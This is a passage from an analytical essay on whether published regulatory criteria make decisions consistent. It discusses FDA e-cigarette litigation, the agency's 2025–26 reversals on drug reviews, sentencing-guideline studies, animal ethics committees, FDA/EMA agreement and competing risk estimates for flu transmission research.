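Defenders of scoring reply that regulators make these judgments anyway. *Applying MCDA to B-R assessment* accepts that weighing benefits against risks is unavoidably subjective, but argues that stating value judgments formally makes them more transparent. Chisholm and colleagues add that experts who disagree about a weight can rerun the model to see whether the answer changes. For natalizumab, the answer usually stays the same. The low weight on PML came to light only because somebody had written it down. A reviewer who privately thought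 PML no worse than 18 infusion reactions could have reached the same conclusion without anyone noticing.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. According to a report for the EMA, a full model is most useful for difficult or contentious cases, where benefits and risks are closely balanced. The FDA allows extra quantitative analysis to inform a decision but not to determine it. It first used multi-criteria scoring for ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. An expert group weighed strokes, heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths against three kinds of bleeding, and the agency then approved the drug for preventing first heart attacks in high-risk patients.

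Scoring makes each decision easier to check, but it doesn't by itself make decisions consistent across drugs. If every drug gets its own panel, one panel may count a stroke as twice as bad as a heart attack and another may count them as equal. Fixing the weights in advance would prevent that, but patients' priorities differ. Someone who expects to need a wheelchair soon may accept a risk of the brain infection PML that a patient with mild symptoms would refuse.

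## Whether regulators can be held to the criteria they publish

A published criterion limits officials only if somebody can make them follow it. In the United States, this depends partly on whether an agency issued the criterion as a binding rule or as guidance. To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them before issuing a final version. The rule then has the force of law, and the agency must follow it until it replaces it with another rule. A binding rule can still contain a loose standard such as "reasonable".

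Guidance is an agency's advice about how it expects to apply the law. Agencies can write it faster than regulations and don't have to follow it. The FDA opens its guidance documents with a boxed notice that the recommendations are non-binding and that other approaches may also satisfy the statute. An agency can even act without regulations or guidance, because the Supreme Court held in 1947 that agencies may generally develop their standards while deciding individual cases, unless a statute forbids it.

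A company that thinks an agency has ignored its own criteria can ask a court to set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a dispute over the government's repeal of a car-safety rule, the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data, explain their decisions, and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency also fails this review if it overlooks an important aspect of the problem.

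*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerns a change in agency policy. The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated a passing swear word on television if the speaker did not mean it literally, then decided that even one could be indecent. Under the Court's approach, an agency that changes its position must show that it is aware of the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not show that the new policy is better than the old one. It must also consider whether people had relied heavily on the old policy.

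Suppose an agency tells heater makers that a six-month safety test is enough, then rejects a heater because nobody tested it for a year. The agency will probably win in court if it acknowledges its earlier advice and explains that heaters have started failing in their eighth month, but it will probably lose if it pretends that it always wanted a year.

### The flavoured e-cigarettes

The Supreme Court applied this approach to e-cigarettes, a fairly new technology, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Under a 2009 statute, companies need the FDA's permission to sell any tobacco product that was not on the American market in February 2007. The agency must refuse unless the maker shows that the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It has to consider the whole population, including how likely smokers are to quit and how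 likely non-users are to start. A mango-flavoured liquid might help a 40-year-old to give up cigarettes and also attract a 15-year-old who has never smoked. Congress did not specify how many smokers would have to quit to make up for each non-user who starts.

The FDA extended the statute to e-cigarettes in 2016, when millions of people were already using them. It delayed enforcement so that makers could apply, and a court eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020. Meanwhile, officials gave advice in public meetings, guidance documents and a proposed rule. They finished the rule in October 2021, after they had begun refusing applications.

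More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. In its first wave of decisions, the FDA refused about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants. Two of these companies, Triton and Vapetasia, made liquids for refillable e-cigarettes in flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They accused the agency of changing its position on four points:

| Point | FDA's earlier advice | FDA's refusals | Supreme Court's view |
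|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | Makers need no specific type of study | Companies lacked a randomised trial, a long-term cohort study or anything equally robust | No change |
| Comparisons | Makers may choose comparison products if they justify the choice | Companies did not show a benefit over tobacco-flavoured products | No change |
| Type of device | Enforcement will focus on flavoured cartridges | Flavoured liquids for refillable devices also attract the young | No change, and good reasons even if there was one |
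| Marketing plans | Plans are "critical" to the review | FDA did not evaluate the plans | FDA did not contest the error; lower court to decide whether it mattered |

The FDA's advice about evidence was encouraging but hedged. Its 2019 guidance, for instance, accepted literature reviews but called them "a less robust form of support". Triton and Vapetasia both relied on a review that found too little evidence to tell whether flavours help people stop smoking. Vapetasia also submitted a survey in which 83% of respondents credited e-cigarettes with helping them quit. The FDA objected that the company had not adequately linked the survey to its own flavoured products.

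The companies suspected that reviewers had used a secret test. In an internal memorandum of July 2021, ten months after the deadline, the FDA called it a "fatal flaw" if an application had neither a randomised trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. In August the agency issued a second memorandum that allowed for other reliable evidence, but rescinded it eight days later, just before refusing the two companies' applications.

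The full Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies in January 2024, concluding that the FDA had performed a "surprise switcheroo" (quoted in National Law Review, 2025). The judges were especially troubled that the FDA had skipped the companies' marketing plans, which described measures to keep their products away from minors, such as checking buyers' ages. The FDA had skipped them "for the sake of efficiency", because no plan it had seen from any company had reduced the risk enough. Five of the court's judges dissented, and five other appeals courts had already sided with the FDA.

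The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the Fifth Circuit. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, found that the FDA had made hardly any commitments it could have broken. The agency had listed many kinds of evidence without promising that any would be enough. It had never specifically told makers to compare sweet flavours with tobacco flavour, but Alito thought this followed naturally from its advice about comparing products and its concern about flavours that appeal to the young. The companies had included such comparisons in their applications, which he took as a sign that they had understood.

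The companies' claim that the FDA had used a secret test failed because courts presume that agencies act properly. The FDA said that the memoranda had played no role in its decisions, and the companies would have needed strong evidence of bad faith to challenge that statement. Applicants will rarely have such evidence, so a court case is a poor way to find out whether reviewers used unpublished criteria.

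The FDA argued that its error on the marketing plans was harmless because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and refused them too. The Fifth Circuit had held that a court can excuse an error only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The justices considered this too strict, but they also doubted the FDA's position, because if courts excused every error that would not have changed the outcome, they would seldom send a flawed decision back. They left the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the question.

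### The case for and against vague guidance

The FDA got into legal trouble over marketing plans partly because it had called them "critical", which was unusually definite. It won on the other three points, where it had hedged, even though Justice Alito described it as "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what applicants needed. This gives agencies an incentive to be vague, since they can't be held to commitments they never made.

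Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion but rejected that description. She thought the FDA had reasonably left makers some flexibility, and that makers should have expected to need rigorous evidence given the danger to young people. The agency was also still learning about the product. In 2020 it was most worried about flavoured cartridges, which are easy to hide, but national surveys then showed young people moving to flavoured disposable e-cigarettes, which suggested they cared more about the flavour than the device. A binding rule aimed only at cartridges would have been out of date within about a year.

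Erika Lietzan, a law professor at the University of Missouri, sees nothing new in the FDA's approach. She explains in *Nothing to See Here, Move Along*, published in The Regulatory Review, that Congress has repeatedly given the agency new kinds of product to review, including food additives, medical devices and generic drugs, without saying exactly what the approval standards mean. The FDA works out the details while companies prepare their applications, and sometimes while it is reviewing them. Its guidance helps companies predict what it will do, but Lietzan thinks no company should expect the agency to stick to it.

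Companies can't expect much help from judges either. Lietzan cites the leading casebook on food and drug law, which records no case of a new drug applicant persuading a court to reverse the FDA's refusal. She says a rejected company's best option is to do more studies and try again. But she thinks leaving companies to piece the rules together from individual decisions undermines the rule of law. Companies that have dealt with the agency for decades are presumably better at working out the rules this way than newcomers.

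The FDA has since made an exception to the flavour comparison. In May 2026 it authorised four flavoured products from Glas, including blueberry and mango. *The Battle over Flavor* (Petrikovsky and Hull, 2026) reports that Glas's study did not show that significantly more smokers switched completely with these flavours than with tobacco flavour. The agency did not require this evidence because it judged that technology restricting access to the device reduced the risk to young people enough.

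The exception may show that the FDA has learned that a lock can change the balance of harm and benefit, or that it waives its own test when it likes. The FDA did at least explain the exception in a memo, which other makers can use in their planning. In June the Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's refusal of another company's menthol products. The judges called the flavour comparison "a balancing test, not a ban", and held that the FDA did not have to turn it into a binding rule.

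It is also uncertain whether the *Fox* approach covers guidance. Laura Dolbow, another law professor, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) that the Supreme Court assumed it did because neither side argued otherwise. If the approach does not cover guidance, an agency could contradict its guidance without acknowledging the change, although it would still have to give reasons for its decision.

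### The FDA's reversals in 2025 and 2026

Drug companies also rely on what FDA officials tell them in private meetings, which is less formal than guidance. In 2025 and 2026, the agency reversed several positions its officials had taken in these meetings. Its leadership also changed in 2026, when Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre that reviews vaccines and gene therapies, left at the end of April and Commissioner Marty Makary left about two weeks later.

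In February 2026 the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna. The company had compared it with a standard-dose vaccine in more than 40,000 people aged 50 or over. According to BioSpace's *Moderna’s flu shot crosses FDA finish line, bouncing back from regulatory roadblock*, Prasad wrote that the control group did not receive the best available standard of care, so the trial was not "adequate and well-controlled". Moderna replied that the FDA's guidance did not require this and that the agency had signed off on the company's trial plans.

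The FDA accepted a revised application after strong criticism from the industry. Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell (2026), in *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine*, put the reversal at about two weeks after the refusal, so Prasad and Makary were still in office. The agency's outside advisers backed the vaccine unanimously in June, and the FDA approved it on 5 August. Moderna must still confirm the benefit for people aged 65 and over in another trial. That condition suggests some remaining doubt about the evidence for this group, but the FDA could examine such doubt during a review instead of refusing to start one.

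uniQure's experience is better evidence of inconsistency, because the agency gave opposite answers about the same data. The company has developed AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons inject into the brain to treat Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder. It compared treated patients with similar untreated people from an existing database, and reported in September 2025 that the therapy had slowed the disease by 75% over three years. According to BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington’s gene therapy after FDA reverses course*, the company says that the FDA had agreed to its protocols and statistical methods. In November 2025, however, officials told uniQure that the agency "no longer agrees" that the data could be the main evidence for an application.

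In March, uniQure (2026) announced that the FDA had strongly recommended a randomised trial with sham surgery, in which some patients would have an operation but not receive the therapy. Many experts and patient groups consider sham surgery of this kind unethical. In a television interview in February, Makary had defended a sceptical view of a treatment he did not name, saying that researchers drilled holes in people's skulls and found "no benefit" at the end of the randomised period. His caution had some basis, since people in a database may differ from trial volunteers in ways that statistical matching misses.

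In June, weeks after Makary's departure, the FDA agreed that the three-year data could support an application for accelerated approval and said that a sham operation might not be necessary. uniQure applied in September, and HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* confirms that the agency accepted the application for review, with a decision due by 1 May 2027. Investment analysts called the four-year results, released in September, "weaker than expected". The FDA has agreed only to consider the evidence and may still refuse the therapy.

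At about the same time, the FDA was open to reconsidering treatments it had rejected from other companies. In June it told REGENXBIO that existing data could be enough for it to reconsider a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, which it had rejected in February. Disc Medicine reached an agreement to resubmit bitopertin, a rare-disease drug also rejected in February.

Replimune applied for a third time for approval of its melanoma treatment RP1 after the FDA rejected it in July 2025 and April 2026. The FDA's reviewers remained opposed. In July 2026 they told outside advisers that the trial was "not interpretable", because patients had taken RP1 with an approved drug and nobody could tell how much of the effect came from each (BioSpace, *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*). The advisers still voted 10 to 3 in favour, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in August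 (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*).

Critics blamed Makary and Prasad for the rejections, but Makary said that every decision during his tenure had followed the recommendation of the agency's primary review team. The RP1 case is consistent with that defence. BioSpace's *Replimune gives cancer immunotherapy a third try after FDA leadership shakeup* also attributes the first rejection to Richard Pazdur, then the agency's head of oncology. On this account, it was the new leaders who departed from their reviewers' view, though with the advisers' support.

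Not every reopened case depended on new leaders. The FDA resumed its review of Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in March 2026, while Prasad and Makary were still at the agency, after the company supplied results from another trial. In July, when their successors were in charge, outside advisers voted 9 to 3 against the therapy.

### What new officials can change

uniQure's two answers came seven months apart, and nobody had to rewrite a criterion in between. According to BioSpace's *UniQure files for FDA, UK approval of first gene therapy*, analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, think that the company's trial fits the FDA's draft guidance on gene therapies for small populations. Under this guidance, comparisons with untreated people outside the trial may be appropriate "in certain contexts". Officials could accept or reject uniQure's comparison without contradicting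 those words. The agency's four-row benefit-risk table leaves them similar freedom, because it does not fix how good a trial must be.

Donald Fink, a former FDA reviewer, argues in BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* that no early agreement should guarantee approval. This is a good defense of the FDA when a trial's results disappoint. It is weaker in uniQure's case, because the company says the FDA had accepted the trial's design, including its comparison group. But outsiders know about most of these meetings only from the companies, which have an interest in presenting the FDA's advice as firmer than it was.

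*Wages and White Lion* would not have helped uniQure much. The company had received unfavourable advice, not a refusal, and courts generally review only final decisions. Litigation is also slow. The FDA refused Triton's products in 2021, and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling did not finally settle the case. Moderna got its reversal in about two weeks, after public criticism. A small company with an obscure product may not attract that much attention, and an agency that reverses a decision under criticism may be correcting a mistake or only avoiding conflict.

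Outsiders can judge such disputes better if they can read the agency's reasons. Capricor said it was surprised by the FDA's first rejection of its therapy because the two had agreed that its mid-stage trial would be enough. Fierce Biotech's *FDA reconsidering Capricor’s snubbed DMD cell therapy after 'lifting' rejection* reports that the agency then began publishing its rejection letters, including one telling Capricor that the therapy had failed to meet the trial's main goal. Capricor disputed the statistics, but outsiders could now see what the two disagreed about. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA appeared to have paused these disclosures in November 2026.

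A month earlier the agency had announced a new framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs. One analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". Investors still don't know how strictly the agency's next leaders will apply it. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, making her the third person to lead the agency in 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

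## Whether published criteria make decisions more consistent

The FDA's two answers on uniQure's gene therapy suggest that an agency can treat the same evidence in opposite ways, but such cases make the news because something has gone wrong. Measuring consistency requires a larger set of decisions, including uneventful ones, and some assurance that the cases were alike. Researchers have done this by sending the same file to two committees, comparing judges who were assigned cases at random, and tracking the same drugs through two agencies. None of these studies involved frontier AI, so they apply to it only by analogy.

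### Committees that review animal experiments

A committee that decides whether scientists may experiment on animals weighs a fairly certain harm against an uncertain benefit, much as a regulator does before allowing a product's release. Under EU Directive 2010/63, scientists need a national authority's approval for experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods, such as octopuses. Reviewers must check that no less harmful method is available. They must also carry out a harm-benefit analysis, judging whether the animals' suffering "is justified by the expected outcome" (directive quoted in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*).

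Suppose a team wants to give 60 mice painful arthritis to test a drug with a one in twenty chance of ever reaching patients. Reviewers must weigh the pain against that chance, but the directive doesn't specify how much pain the chance justifies. *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions* says one aim of the directive was to make these evaluations consistent and transparent. But Brønstad, Newcomer and colleagues (2016), in *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments*, reported that committees at many institutions thought the relevant factors and methods were poorly defined or missing. The same working group proposed its own method in *Recommendations for Addressing Harm–Benefit Analysis and Implementation in Ethical Evaluation* (Laber, Newcomer and colleagues, 2016). Hajosi and Grimm (2025), in *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out*, still described the available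 guidance as sparse and often incomplete, and assembled another method from its useful parts.

In the best-known test of whether such committees agree, *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) recruited 50 US committees and had a second committee review each of 150 proposals that another had already decided. The grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan to assign the proposals at random. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated, and most of the proposals that one committee rejected were approved by the other.

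Committees can agree most of the time even when their decisions are unrelated. If two committees each approved 90% of proposals by drawing lots, they would give the same answer 82% of the time, because both approve so much. But the second committee would also approve 90% of the proposals that the first had refused, so a scientist could learn nothing about a proposal from its refusal.

The proposals themselves may have been part of the problem. Reviewers judged 61% of them to be hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the kind and number of animals. Favouritism may also have contributed. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory workers, reports a critic's finding that American committees approve an average of 98% of their own institutions' proposals, and that 82% of committee members have a vested interest in animal research. If committees are lenient with colleagues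 and strict with strangers, their decisions will differ even when they all read the criterion the same way.

Plous and Herzog studied American committees, which don't have to carry out the EU's harm-benefit analysis. Their result shows how poorly committees can agree when they have a general duty to review, but not how much an explicit weighing of harms and benefits would help. Later research gives some reason to doubt that explicit weighing helps much without better guidance. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies from several countries, published between 2012 and 2022. The studies relied on surveys, interviews, membership lists, documents and transcripts, which are more useful for explaining disagreement than for measuring it.

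Committees generally discussed harms more often and in more detail than benefits. Application forms seldom included questions about benefits, and some committee members said they had been told not to consider social value. A Swedish study of 18 documents from six committees found that the reasons given for decisions were vague. A second Swedish study, of 47 committee members, found that some would use more animals if each suffered less, while about a third rejected that trade-off. A committee can hardly apply a harm-benefit criterion consistently without information about the benefit, and requiring that information on the application form would be an easy improvement.

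### Federal sentencing before and after guidelines

Reiss found that the case for administrative rules lacked before-and-after studies. American criminal courts made that kind of study possible, and their criteria were far more specific than those of the animal committees.

Federal judges used to choose sentences within very wide limits. In a study published in 1974, an early example of what is now called a noise audit, researchers gave identical files to 50 judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked each to propose sentences. For one offender, the harshest judge proposed 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient proposed 3 years. The judges' answers were spread across the range, so the disparity was not due to a few outliers. But *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) points out that the judges never saw a defendant or heard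 a lawyer. A later analysis traced much of the spread to the judges' different guesses about how soon parole boards would release people.

In 1984 Congress set up a commission to write binding sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. A judge scores the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, then finds where the two scores meet in a grid of 258 boxes. Each box contains a range of sentences, with the top at most 25% above the bottom. A judge could give a sentence outside the range only if the case had unusual features, or if the prosecutor asked for a shorter sentence because the offender had helped to convict others.

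Anderson and colleagues measured the effect on real sentences in courts that assign cases to judges at random. Judges in the same office should receive similar mixes of crimes, so a lasting difference between their average sentences must come from the judges. After dropping offices whose caseloads did not look randomly assigned, they had 77,201 cases from 1981 to 1993. They also allowed for the differences that chance alone would produce between identical judges.

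The expected gap between two judges in the same office fell from an estimated 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. By this measure, the new regime removed about a third of the difference between judges. In months, the gap fell less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences were getting longer. With an average sentence of 35 months, an 11% gap separates a judge who averages 33 months from one who averages 37.

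The guidelines may not have caused all of the improvement. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for many drug crimes in 1986, and about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines, yet the gap had already narrowed by then. The most cautious comparison, which left out 1988 as a year of transition, showed a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, used a different measure and also found a modest improvement. In their data, the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% ten years later. These shares are small because most of the variation comes from the crimes, but they can still mean a few extra months in prison.

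Neither study covered decisions made before a case reached the judge. Under the guidelines, the sentence for a drug crime depends heavily on the quantity of drugs, and an undercover agent can often choose how much to buy. Prosecutors choose the charges and decide whether to ask for leniency. In 1994, judges in eastern Pennsylvania sentenced below the guideline range in 49.3% of cases because the offender had cooperated. In Connecticut, where a committee had to approve each request for leniency, the figure was 8.5%. Anderson and colleagues think limiting judges may have increased the effect of these earlier choices on the final sentence.

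### When the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. In December 2007, *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to judges who sentenced outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to leave the range because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy. If binding guidelines had made judges more consistent, sentences should have varied more from judge to judge after these rulings.

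Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, tested this with 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses that appeared to assign them at random. She compared the average judge with one who was a standard deviation harsher, or more lenient, which roughly means stricter or softer than five-sixths of the judges in the same courthouse:

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Extra sentence from a harsher judge (months) | Same, without mandatory-minimum cases (months) | Extra chance that a lenient judge goes below the range unprompted (percentage points) |
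|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding, with deferential appeals | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, with strict appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Dec 2007 – Sep 2009 | Advisory, with more deferential appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

The extra sentence doubled between the first period and the last, from 2.6 months (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.5) to 5.3 (4.5 to 6.2), so the expected gap between two judges rose from about three months to six. But half of the increase came before *Booker*, when the guidelines were still binding. With mandatory-minimum cases excluded, practically all of it did. Sentence lengths alone are therefore weak evidence that making the guidelines advisory increased the differences between judges.

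The last column is more convincing because it counts only the occasions when a judge went below the range without a prosecutor's request for leniency, which comes closer to measuring whether judges followed the guidelines. Differences between judges were smallest when appeal courts examined such decisions afresh, and more than doubled once the guidelines were advisory and appeal courts had to defer to the trial judge. A criterion seems to constrain people more when somebody else will check how they applied it.

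In the published version of her paper, which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang (2014) reports that prosecutors appeared to consider which judge had the case when deciding whether to charge a crime that carries a mandatory minimum. Some of the differences between judges in her data may therefore come from prosecutors' charging decisions.

Judges' sentences still differed afterwards. TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done* compared judges' average prison sentences between 2014 and 2018 at 155 courthouses with two or more judges. The averages were within six months of each other at only 23 courthouses. These are raw averages, so chance and differences in the cases judges heard account for some of the spread.

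A regulator deciding on a new technology is in a worse position to use a grid than a sentencing judge. Judges sentence people for crimes that have already happened, using facts such as drug weight and the number of earlier convictions. They also see the same crimes often, and Kaplow would expect a detailed rule to be worth writing under those conditions. A regulator has to predict harm from a product that may resemble nothing before it. It could still put the familiar parts of the decision into fixed categories, as the European risk matrix does with injuries. Experience with prosecutors suggests that discretion would then move to whoever supplies the inputs, such as the toxicologist who picks the studies or the engineer who picks the safety tests.

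### American and European drug decisions

The FDA and the EMA weigh a drug's benefits against its risks by judgment, without a fixed grid like those used in criminal sentencing. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications*, Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2019) compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications between 2014 and 2016. The agencies made the same initial decision in 91% of cases. According to a legal commentary by Paquet, agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a second look.

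In most of the early disagreements, the EMA approved a drug that the FDA first declined. RAPS counts eight drugs that the EMA approved at the first attempt and the FDA approved only later. The reverse happened with ixazomib, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, which the EMA first declined and then approved. The agencies never agreed on two drugs, which the EMA approved and the FDA did not. These were corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

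The 91% figure isn't comparable with the animal committees' result, though it looks much better. Two agencies that each approved 95% of applications at random would agree on about 90% of them. Measuring how similarly the FDA and the EMA distinguish good drugs from bad ones would require comparing the number of drugs that both refused with the number that only one refused. The study also leaves out drugs that a company submitted to only one agency, some of which the other might have turned down. The agencies' own officials conducted the study, and they have an interest in showing that the agencies agree.

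Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* reports that the agencies disagreed mainly because they drew different conclusions about efficacy from the same data, or because companies had given them different clinical data. The differences in data were partly due to timing. According to FDAnews' *FDA and EMA on the Same Page for Most Drug Approval Decisions*, the data submitted to the EMA often differed when a company had applied to the FDA first. Better criteria would not resolve disagreements that arise because regulators saw different evidence.

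Agencies can also agree on an approval while reading the evidence differently. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 study, looked at cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through faster procedures and that regulators in the EU, Australia or Japan approved later. In 19 of 28 cases, the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but departed from it in at least one part of the analysis. Australia's regulator matched the FDA fully in only 5 of 18 cases. A tally of approvals doesn't show these differences, but they matter to a company that needs to know which results will count in its next trial.

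### What seems to help

Comparing animal research, sentencing and drug approval makes some explanations more plausible than others, but the three fields differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove which feature of a criterion matters.

*Specific wording* is the best-supported explanation, because the sentencing studies compared the same court system under different rules. It can't be the whole explanation, since the drug agencies rarely reach opposite decisions under a loose standard. The agencies have the advantage of *shared evidence*, because a drug maker usually gives both of them controlled trials with defined outcomes. By contrast, many of the proposals that Plous and Herzog's committees received were hard even to understand. Reviewers who can't follow a proposal have to fill the gaps with their own assumptions, which differ from person to person.

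*Review by others* seems to make decisions more consistent when the reviewer can overturn them, judging from how judges behaved when appeals were strict. Advice from colleagues has a weaker record. Some judges in the 1974 experiment had experience of sentencing councils, where a judge consults two colleagues before sentencing, but they were no more consistent than the rest. Most American research institutions now let a single committee member approve an animal experiment, according to *Institutional animal care and use committees*. This is quicker, but it removes the chance for anyone else to object.

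The evidence for *feedback* is the weakest. The EMA says that its working groups with the FDA, on subjects such as rare diseases and biostatistics, may have helped the two agencies reach similar decisions, though the agencies decide separately. In Yang's data, judges appointed after *Booker* were almost 5 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to go below the range unprompted. Judges appointed earlier may have become used to following the guidelines during the years when they were binding. Both the similarity between the agencies' decisions and the difference between the judges could have causes other than feedback.

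A government could measure the consistency of its own AI reviews fairly cheaply by giving the same file of a model's test results to two teams that don't confer, and asking each whether it would allow the release, on what conditions and why. Some of the files would have to describe models that ought to fail, because two teams that approve everything will always agree. The method used to study sentencing needs dozens of cases for each judge, and developers release too few frontier models for that.

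Even perfect agreement would not show that the decisions were right. Anderson and colleagues count only differences that depend on who decides, so by their definition there is no disparity if every judge punishes crack cocaine more harshly than the same weight of powder cocaine. That difference may still be unfair, and judges complained that the guidelines were as arbitrary as anything they had replaced. Drug agencies can also agree and be wrong about the facts. If the FDA and the EMA both rely on a trial too small to reveal a rare and fatal side effect, they will probably both approve the drug, exposing patients in the United States and Europe to the risk.

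## Where weighing fails because probabilities are unknown

When officials can't agree how likely a harm is, Sunstein favours using break-even analysis to calculate how likely it would have to be to justify a restriction. If delaying a technology costs $10 billion and would avert a $1 trillion harm, the delay is worthwhile once the harm is more than 1% likely. If the delay would avert only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 2%.

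Break-even analysis can settle a disagreement when every credible estimate falls on the same side of the cut-off. If experts put the probability of harm anywhere from 2% to 10%, they don't need to agree on a figure, because delay is the better choice across the whole range. But if their estimates run from 0.001% to 10%, the expected harm is anywhere between $10 million and $100 billion, and the published test can't decide between release and delay. Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve this, because the answer depends on which average is used. The ordinary mean of the two extremes is about 5%, which favours delay, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is 0.1%, which favours release.

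When the probability of harm is unknown, the burden of proof and the default outcome decide the case. If the maker has to show that the probability is below 1%, it will fail and the technology will stay off the market. The technology will go on sale if the regulator instead has to show that the probability is above 1%, because the regulator can't do so either. The European Commission's 2000 communication on precaution lets authorities shift the burden case by case, so a maker may not find out which side will lose until the dispute has begun.

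### Two estimates of the risk from flu research

American officials have faced a much wider gap between estimates when deciding whether to fund experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. In late 2011, government advisers reviewed two draft papers by scientists who had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Supporters hoped such work would help prevent a pandemic by letting health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, while critics feared that an accident could start one.

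Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the probabilities of the steps from an accident to a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had reported 4 staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. Models put the chance that one infection would spread out of control at between 5% and 60%. Each laboratory doing this work would therefore have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. A flu pandemic might infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They give 2 million as the lowest toll of an actual pandemic, but their inputs produce about 17 million, which is also the figure that fits an expected toll of 2,000.)

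Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who does such experiments, replied that an infection at his laboratory would spread to other people far less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same kind of multiplication but added several reductions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly all of them:

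| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Size of reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4-fold | There are too few years of data to show this |
| He counts infections per worker, and only 10 people have access to his laboratory | About 3.4-fold | People with access differ greatly in how much time they spend in the laboratory |
| His laboratory has better equipment and training | 10-fold | It deserves some credit, but the number is arbitrary |
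| Staff are vaccinated | About 3-fold | The vaccine may not work on a new strain, and the original rate already includes many protected workers |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an accident | 5-fold | As for vaccines, and somebody must notice the accident |
| Infected staff would give off less virus | 100-fold | 5- to 8-fold is more realistic, if the treatment works |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100-fold | No data support the number, and somebody must notice the exposure |
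| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2-fold | This contradicts the original reason for the experiments |

Together, the reductions lower the upper end of the first estimate by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier based the vaccine and drug figures on clinical studies, but he acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of the equipment and training. Without the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, his figure of 33 billion years would fall to about 330,000 years.

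The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not rule out a rate close to the original 0.2% a year. When no cases have been observed, statisticians often divide three by the number of observations to estimate the highest rate still compatible with the data. Here, that rate is 0.15% a year.

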